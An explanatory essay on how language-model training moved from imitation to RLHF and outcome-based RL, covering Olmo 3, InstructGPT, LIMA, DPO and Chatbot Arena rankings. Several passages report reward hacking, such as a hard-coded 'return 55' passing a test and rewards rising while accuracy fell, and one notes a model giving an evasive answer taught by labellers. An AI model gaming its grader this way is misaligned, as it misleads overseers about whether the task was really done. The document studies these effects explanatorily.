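# Why language model developers moved from imitation to outcome-based reinforcement learning, and whether one could hold back

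## What separates imitation from outcome-based reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve a score. Until about 2022, developers mostly scored a model on how well it predicted existing text, most of it written by people. They then added a score for how much people would like its answers and later, on a large scale, a score for whether its answers worked.

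Imitation training uses existing text, while outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) uses the results of the model's own attempts. Current models go through both, usually with a stage of preference training in between.

### The stages in order

Few developers publish their full training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI does, for models of modest size (7 and 32 billion parameters), and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each step.

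Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and similar sources, learning to predict each token from the ones before it. It then trained on a further 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a shorter run on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its sources. Even at this stage, the text is not purely human, since the extra 100 billion tokens deliberately included instructions with answers and worked "thinking traces".

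Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training, but on prompts paired with good answers. In the simplest case, people write the answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the institute used about 2.3 million examples, and other language models wrote most of the reasoning in them.

Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Olmo 3 used 200,000 pairs, with the better answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse one from a model about fifty times smaller. The team added this stage because more fine-tuning on the larger model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse, which they took as a sign of "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The same answers became useful again once each was paired with a worse one.

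In the last stage, RL, the model makes several attempts at a prompt that comes without an answer, and a grader scores them. Olmo 3's RL stage used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. The 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days, about 47 for the base model and about 9 for everything after it. The effect of each stage varied by task. On one coding benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.8 after SFT, 75.1 after preference training and 75.2 after RL. On a test of following precise instructions, its score fell from 77.9 after SFT to 75.9 after preference training, then rose to 88.2 after RL.

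Other developers arrange the later stages differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models trained with fine-tuning and then RL. DeepSeek replaced a final RL stage on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each token.

### The two objectives

Pretraining and SFT minimise the same quantity, the cross-entropy loss:

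$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. Each example has a prompt $x$ (empty in pretraining) and a text $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in $y$. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01.

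Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, spell out what this amounts to. Up to a constant that training cannot change, the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ that is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right],$$

which is zero only when they agree. So the ideal product of imitation training is a model that writes as its data does, mistakes included. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, add a practical weakness: a model that has learnt only from good demonstrations can stray, while writing, into situations that the demonstrations never covered, and its errors then compound.

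RL maximises a different quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Now $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts, and the model generates the answer $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for the whole answer. $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL began, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drifting away from it.

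For a given $\beta$ above zero, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With a reward of 0 or 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, training would multiply the odds of a successful answer against a failed one by about 22,000, and leave the successful answers in the same proportions to one another as before. The KL term in effect keeps some imitation in the RL objective, since it ties the model to what the earlier stages taught it. Developers often omit it. Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, notes in his lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that developers usually set $\beta$ to zero for RL on short mathematics problems, but are bringing the term back for long agent tasks, where it helps keep training stable.

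### One small program, scored both ways

Lambert's example of a checkable task is writing a function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The check is whether `fib(10)` equals 55.

Suppose the training data contains a short loop as the solution to a programming problem, and two imaginary models are given that problem. Model A reproduces the loop almost exactly. Its output varies only in the number of repetitions, with probability 0.4 on the correct bound and 0.6 on a bound that stops one step early. Model B writes a correct recursive function 95% of the time and the loop from the training data the other 5%.

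On the training example, model A has a loss of about 0.9 and model B a loss of about 3.0, so A is much better by cross-entropy. But three in five of A's programs return 34 and fail, while B's programs always pass. With the test result as reward, A averages 0.4 and B averages 1. Cross-entropy gives no credit for a correct program that differs from the example, and it penalizes an error that makes the program fail only as it would any other improbable token. The two measures would agree if a model perfectly matched a large collection of correct programs, but no model does.

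The test also gives full reward to a function whose only line is `return 55`, or to one that nobody can read. Imitation would rarely produce `return 55`, because programmers rarely write it in answer to such a request, but RL makes it more likely each time the model happens to produce it and it passes the test. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well with the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. More tests would catch this trick but would still leave some things unmeasured. The problem also occurs in small projects. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few processors, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

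### Preference, outcome and process rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) falls between these two kinds of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. After SFT, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. In the usual version, it gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))})$. This score is the reward in the RL objective above, normally with the KL term.

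RLHF therefore resembles outcome-based RL in judging a whole answer that the model wrote itself, but it includes no check that the answer is correct. A tidy, well-commented `fib` with the wrong bound might well score higher than a cramped one that works, since nobody has to run either. The score also reflects the preferences of the people who compared the answers, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow pool of labellers among the method's limits. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3's preference stage, is closer to imitation because it trains on a stored set of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model and no new attempts by the model.

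Outcome-based RL rewards a model for its results instead of for predicted human approval. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which summarises an open training recipe, describes RL with verifiable rewards as replacing RLHF's learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based verifier that returns yes or no. The optimisation method can stay the same.

Process rewards score the individual steps of an attempt. For `fib`, a process reward could give credit for the right starting values and mark down the line with the wrong bound, whereas the outcome reward is just zero. Step-by-step feedback is more informative, but *UFT* (2025) points out that it is expensive to prepare. Some researchers avoid this expense by learning a step-by-step reward from attempts scored only on their final outcome.

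Real training runs mix learned and verifiable rewards. Olmo 3's RL stage used programs to grade responses where possible and another language model to judge open-ended chat. Lambert calls the clean division between the two kinds of reward a teaching device.

### Where the border blurs

A developer can also train a model for outcomes without running anything called RL. The developer has the model write many versions of `fib`, discards those that fail the test, and applies ordinary SFT to the rest. A few lines of algebra show that this is also RL, even though it looks like imitation and uses a cross-entropy loss.

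Take one prompt $x$, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model's success rate is $\rho(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, which is also its expected reward. Let $\theta_0$ be the current parameters. The attempts that survive the filter follow the distribution

$$\pi^+(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{\rho(\theta_0)}.$$

Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of these survivors. The gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change of parameters raises that average fastest, is

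$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^+}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\frac{1}{\rho(\theta_0)}\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

At $\theta=\theta_0$ the rule $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$ applies. The sum becomes $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is $\nabla_\theta\rho$, and so the whole expression equals

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\theta_0)}{\rho(\theta_0)}.$$

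That is the gradient of expected reward (with $\beta=0$) times a positive number. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the same identity for decisions made over many steps.

Russo notes that the result holds exactly only for the first update after sampling. If the developer keeps training on the same batch, later updates pull the model towards the successes of an older version of itself.

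For a single task, the factor $1/\rho$ only rescales the gradient, but across several tasks it can change the gradient's direction. If each task contributes equally to the fine-tuning, however few of its attempts passed, the ordinary RL gradient is multiplied by 100 for a task that the model solves once in a hundred tries, and by 2 for a task that it solves half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this weighted version maximises the logarithm of the success rate, and that ordinary RL is a first-order approximation to it. If all the passing attempts are pooled instead, every task gets the same factor, and the gradient has the same direction as in ordinary RL.

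RL often learns from failures too, which the filter throws away. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models, comes close to supervised learning on both successes and failures, with weights that make the failures less likely. At that first update, though, failures get a negative weight because the average reward is subtracted from every attempt's reward, and this subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged and mostly reduces noise. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that methods that drop the failures have the advantage of being stable, because their objective cannot grow without limit.

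A single round of filtering may achieve very little. Russo imagines a choice between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a model that picks each equally often. Perfect imitation of the model's successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the possible gain. The method gains its power from repetition. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of decision problems, repeated rounds lead to the best behaviour that can be built from actions the starting model had some chance of taking.

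Huang and colleagues distinguish imitation from outcome-based RL by where the target comes from, which is a better guide than the loss function. In pretraining and SFT, the target is a fixed body of text. In RL with pass-or-fail rewards, it is the model's own successful attempts, so it changes as the model changes. A developer that used only SFT would effectively be doing outcome-based RL if it sampled from its model, tested the samples and refilled its data set every round. Olmo 3's SFT data falls in between, because the target was fixed but chosen partly by test results. For many of the Python problems, the team sampled up to 16 solutions from another company's reasoning model and kept those that passed automatically written tests.

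### The safety motive for imitation

Some researchers would prefer models to stay mostly imitative for safety reasons. A model that copies people may inherit human limits and habits, and would then tend to approach tasks in ways people recognise. Optimising for results favours whatever passes the check, which may include methods nobody intended. `return 55` is a harmless example, but a capable agent working at length on real systems could take an unintended shortcut that does damage before anyone notices.

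## Why was human feedback added to supervised fine-tuning?

A base model continues text, so a person who types a request into one may get more requests instead of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model of 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts in French. When asked what a list was for in a short program, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Both are reasonable continuations, since the web is full of writing exercises and exam papers. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time. Labellers also found made-up information in 41% of outputs from GPT-3 models on tasks such as summarization,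 where an answer should use only the text supplied.

SFT was the obvious fix. OpenAI paid people to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. In early 2021 it offered the resulting model to customers of its API, a paid service that lets other companies' software send text to a model. By then its researchers had evidence, from a narrower task, that a model could do better than the examples people wrote for it.

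### Better summaries than the ones in the data

That task was summarizing Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) raised two weaknesses of imitation described earlier. The training loss in imitation penalizes an invented fact much like an unexpected synonym, and the model also learns from the bad examples in its training data.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to reproduce the short summaries that writers had added to about 123,000 posts. Labellers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the team used their choices to train the models further with RLHF. The RL algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small.

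In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those the Reddit users had written. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. A model that wrote exactly as the Reddit users did would score 50%, so the smaller model did better than perfect imitation would. Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries. Labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time after a correction for length. That model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned to do so, even though it had no training on news summaries.

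The team trained several models against an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until high scores from the reward model predicted summaries that people disliked.

Training the larger model with RL also took about 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. For that reason, Stiennon and colleagues did not put equal resources into collecting carefully written summaries for the supervised models to learn from. Their result is strong evidence that feedback works better than imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but nobody knows how much of the gap better examples would have closed.

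### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to requests from OpenAI's customers and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

For SFT, the contractors wrote answers to 12,725 prompts, most of which they had also written. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, which came mostly from customers. Four ranked answers yield 6 pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36, although comparisons from the same prompt provide much of the same information. The RL stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no further human labels, since the reward model scored each answer. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the model being trained had 175 billion.

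The team tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences.

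These figures include the effect of SFT as well as RLHF. A fairer comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, to which labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time. InstructGPT also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Depending on the wording of the prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 23–25% for GPT-3, 21–27% for the SFT model and 32–69% for InstructGPT. SFT made true answers more common under every wording, but it did not do the same for answers that were both true and informative. The comparison with the SFT model is still uneven, because InstructGPT learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts as well as from the demonstrations. OpenAI did not test how well SFT would have done if the contractors had spent the same total effort only on writing answers.

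InstructGPT also learned its labellers' preferences. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The team had told labellers to reward humility, and suspected that this instruction caused the answer.

### The alignment tax

RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table gives their scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation. Higher scores are better.

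| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The remedy was more imitation. During RL, the team added updates that trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, so the full objective became

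$$J(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the RL objective from the previous section, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretraining data, $z$ is a text from it and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. This recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and took HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, while labellers liked the answers about as much as before. It did little for DROP, but most of the damage there dated from SFT. A stronger KL penalty was not a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised the penalty to a hundred times its usual value and still could not undo the losses. The models that OpenAI called InstructGPT are the ones with pretraining text mixed in, so the first commercially important RLHF model was still partly in imitation training during its RL stage.

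The team had a practical reason to care about this tax. If a safety technique makes a model less capable, customers have a reason to choose a model without it, so companies may not adopt the technique.

### A small cost on top of a large one

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a day at a million billion operations per second). SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9, and RLHF took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. These figures exclude the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues said that data collection and all training runs together cost a fraction of what was spent on GPT-3.

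A company that had already paid for a base model could therefore improve it more in its customers' eyes by spending a little on feedback than by training a model a hundred times larger. The smaller model would also be much cheaper to run, because the computation needed to write each token grows roughly with the number of parameters.

The improvement was also in the work customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. The team also fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks that lean towards tasks a program can easily mark. Labellers liked these versions less than OpenAI's own SFT model. No simple program can mark a brainstorm or an advertisement, so in 2022 human judgement was the only practical source of reward for most of what customers were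 buying.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's API. This decision is better evidence than the preference scores that OpenAI saw commercial value in the method, because the scores came from contractors, not paying customers.

### ChatGPT and the spread of the method

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in much the same way, as a free website on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In December, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business, and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), a review of language models, describes the release as the start of a race among laboratories and companies. The timing is consistent with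 that account, but ChatGPT differed from earlier products in having a stronger base model and a free chat window as well as RLHF, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its success.

By then, Anthropic was also working on RLHF. Former OpenAI staff had founded the company in 2021, and that year it proposed general-purpose assistants as a test case for alignment research. OpenAI adopted that work's standard that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. In 2022 Anthropic published its own RLHF assistant and released about 166,000 of the human comparisons collected for it. It then replaced many of the human judgements with those of a language model that followed a written list of principles, a method it called Constitutional AI.

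Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes an open model trained on 27,540 written demonstrations and more than 1.4 million human comparisons of model answers. The team checked 180 demonstrations by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good, so it stopped buying demonstrations and moved the annotation effort to comparisons.

Many of Meta's researchers initially preferred demonstrations, which give the model a signal at every token, and considered RL unstable and somewhat obscure. *Llama 2* gives several reasons why they changed their minds. People's writing varies widely in quality, and a model that imitates it learns their worst answers along with their best. People are more consistent when they choose between two answers. Imitation also limits the model to what the best annotators can write, whereas people can recognise better answers than they could produce.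 Meta also found comparisons cheaper and faster to collect. These reasons come from the team's experience rather than a controlled test, since Meta did not train a rival model on an equally expensive set of demonstrations.

Meta's version of RLHF stayed close to SFT for the first four of its five rounds. In those rounds, the team used the filter-and-fine-tune loop from the previous section, with the reward model's score in place of a test. After the fourth round, Meta added PPO on top.

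Human raters then compared pairs of responses, one from the largest model and one from ChatGPT, as visitors to the public ranking site Chatbot Arena had begun to do. The model won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%. The roughly 4,000 prompts included no coding or reasoning. So by mid-2023 a second company had used the recipe to match ChatGPT, at least in conversation, and had published the details.

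Preference training also became simpler. As *InstructionCP* (2024) recounts, researchers looked for ways to do without a learned reward, and Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It follows from the formula in the previous section for the best possible model, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned round, that formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

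$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The predicted chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(d_1-d_2)}},\qquad d_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}.$$

DPO adjusts the model to raise this number for the choices people made. This simpler procedure let groups that could not run PPO at scale train models on preferences.

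### The case for a thousand good examples

Two months before Llama 2, another team, also mostly from Meta, had argued that nearly all of this was unnecessary. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

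"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts with answers, without RL or preference data. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, and the team wrote 200 of the answers itself in a consistent, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared answers from the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4.

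The figures include ties, so people still strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The result was nonetheless remarkable for a thousand examples, because the commercial products in the comparison had used far more human data. LIMA also beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In separate tests on a smaller model, using up to sixteen times as many examples from one forum brought no improvement, while more varied prompts and better answers did.

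LIMA was weaker in conversations than on single questions, and it lost track of the request within three exchanges in six of ten live conversations. After the team added 30 example dialogues to the training data, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. This supports the claim that the model already had the ability, but it also means somebody has to notice each gap and write examples for it. LIMA gave safe replies to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues concede that it was less robust than a commercial product and that the work of writing such examples is hard to scale up.

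Later work supports part of the claim. *Llama 2* cites LIMA as similar in spirit to its own finding that a few clean examples beat millions of mediocre ones. But Meta settled on tens of thousands, and then put most of its effort into RLHF. By 2025 the Allen Institute was using millions of SFT examples for Olmo 3, and it still needed preference pairs. A thousand examples can turn a strong base model into a presentable assistant, but a company competing for users on every kind of request also cares about the last few points of quality and about rare failures, where LIMA was weakest.

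### Did a safety method speed up the race?

RLHF came partly from people worried about the dangers of advanced AI, who first used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. After ChatGPT's success, Paul Christiano, who led that work and is an author of both OpenAI papers described above, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He starts from the view that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he argues that researchers could study those problems properly only once the basic method worked. He adds that progress on RLHF is not automatically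 progress on alignment.

Christiano argued that RLHF had little effect on companies' revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more commercially important.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed, arguing that SFT was simply worse than RLHF and that ChatGPT had attracted more investment to AI than any other product, which made an extra $10 billion believable. The same discussion includes a guess that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, of which $10 billion would be 2% to 5%. Nobody in the discussion could measure either the extra investment or the total.

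The experiments in this section offer some support for both sides. LIMA's results fit Christiano's claim that imitation was nearly good enough for a chatbot. InstructGPT's 73% preference rate over its own SFT version fits the critic's claim, as does Meta's decision to buy over a million comparisons. But even if RLHF had a large advantage, the people who developed it for safety reasons sped up the industry only if others would have taken longer to develop it. A defender of the work, commenting under Christiano's post, doubted that others would have been slower. John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Schulman, the lead author of PPO, was an RL specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3. The defender argued that he would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. This is a plausible guess about one laboratory, and it suggests that the safety researchers' work put the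 industry ahead by months or a few years rather than permanently changing its direction.

Other critics thought RLHF was risky in itself. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* argues that RL makes a model more goal-directed than a base model, and retells Christiano's story about a model that OpenAI had trained too long on a reward for positive sentiment. The model steered the text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

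## Do chatbot rankings and engagement metrics shape training?

InstructGPT learned from a few dozen contractors. Once chatbots had a mass audience, developers could also collect feedback from far more people, almost for free. Visitors to a ranking website voted on anonymous answers, and chatbot users clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Developers have used at least some of these votes and ratings in training. It is much less clear how much the desire for revenue determined what they trained their models to do.

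### How votes become a rating

University researchers opened the ranking website in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, from models that the site picks and labels only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't favor a well-known name.

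*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and that these votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The conversations were short, though, averaging 1.3 exchanges.

To turn votes into a ranking, the site gives each model a score $\xi$ and fits the scores to the votes with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}}$$

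A win against a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one, and the site can rank two models that were never compared directly. The reward model in RLHF uses the same formula, but it scores single answers instead of whole models.

The published scores stretch $\xi$ onto the scale familiar from chess ratings, on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. For a gap of $d$ points, the higher-rated model's chance of winning is

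$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

With $d=50$, $10^{-0.125}$ is about 0.75, so the chance is $1/1.75$, or 57%. A gap of 100 points gives a 64% chance. Two models 50 points apart can be many places apart on the leaderboard, but someone who compared them ten times would still have about a one-in-five chance of preferring the lower-rated one more often. Arena now publishes a range beside each rank, from the best to the worst position that the margins of error allow.

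### Why a rank became valuable

Customers could learn little from multiple-choice tests about how a chatbot would handle an open-ended request, and the Arena leaderboard filled that gap. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the de facto standard for comparing models, with great influence over the press, the industry and academic research. The paper also shows how closely developers competed for first place. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. A developer usually has several candidate models with different strengths, and a clear lead on the leaderboard can determine which one it releases.

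The ranking has also become a business. LMArena (2026), which sells evaluations to developers and other companies, announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It said that OpenAI, Google and xAI all used its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", among other things. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company raised more money in October at nearly twice that valuation. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million in June.

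So the developers that compete on the leaderboard are also among Arena's customers. The sums show that companies will pay a good deal to measure what users prefer, but not how much ranking first earns a developer or helps it raise money.

Arena's way of measuring models has meanwhile become more like RLHF. In July, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena launched automatic evaluations that rank models using reward models it built from millions of its users' preferences.

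### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and Nan worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. With colleagues at other institutions, they examined about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

Arena allowed developers to enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the scores and publish only the score of the model they released. Singh and colleagues counted the private variants entered between January and March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, all shortly before the launch of Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Arena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's systems could handle, and that large laboratories submitted more because they build more models.

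A developer that tests many variants and keeps the best score benefits partly from luck, because the highest of many noisy ratings tends to be too high. Cohere showed this by entering two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

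How much a developer gains by testing several variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect by drawing variants from a bell curve, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the width of the curve was arbitrary and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

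A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. If a model gets 3,000 votes, split about evenly, the standard error of its rating is

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{3000}}\approx 6.3\text{ points}.$$

The highest-rated of 50 identical models would on average be rated a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points. That corresponds to a win rate of 52%, and new votes after release would gradually remove the error.

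But variants usually differ. Cohere also entered two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both strong candidates in its internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. Their margins of error overlap too, but more votes would not erase real differences between versions. Arena thinks a benchmark should identify the better version. The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response missed the point, because a developer that can test dozens of models and quietly drop those that score poorly has a strong incentive to optimize for the leaderboard.

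Willison's objection is more directly relevant to training than the argument about statistics. A developer that builds 27 versions and releases the one voters like best has optimised for their votes, even if it never used those votes in a loss function.

The battles also supply training material. A developer that runs its own API sees every prompt that Arena sends to its models. A developer whose models run on someone else's servers could get only public data, or request a fifth of the conversations involving its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles. Since the two open groups in the study total 38.6%, the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

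The study also found that, on their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It still had that rule in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025). The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives publicly available models a roughly equal chance of appearing. It still allows tests of several private variants, and Arena still shares conversations from those tests with developers "to help them improve their models".

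### What Arena data is worth in training

Singh and colleagues tested the value of this material by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter base model three times, for the same number of steps, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. GPT-4o chose between each model's answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

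| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

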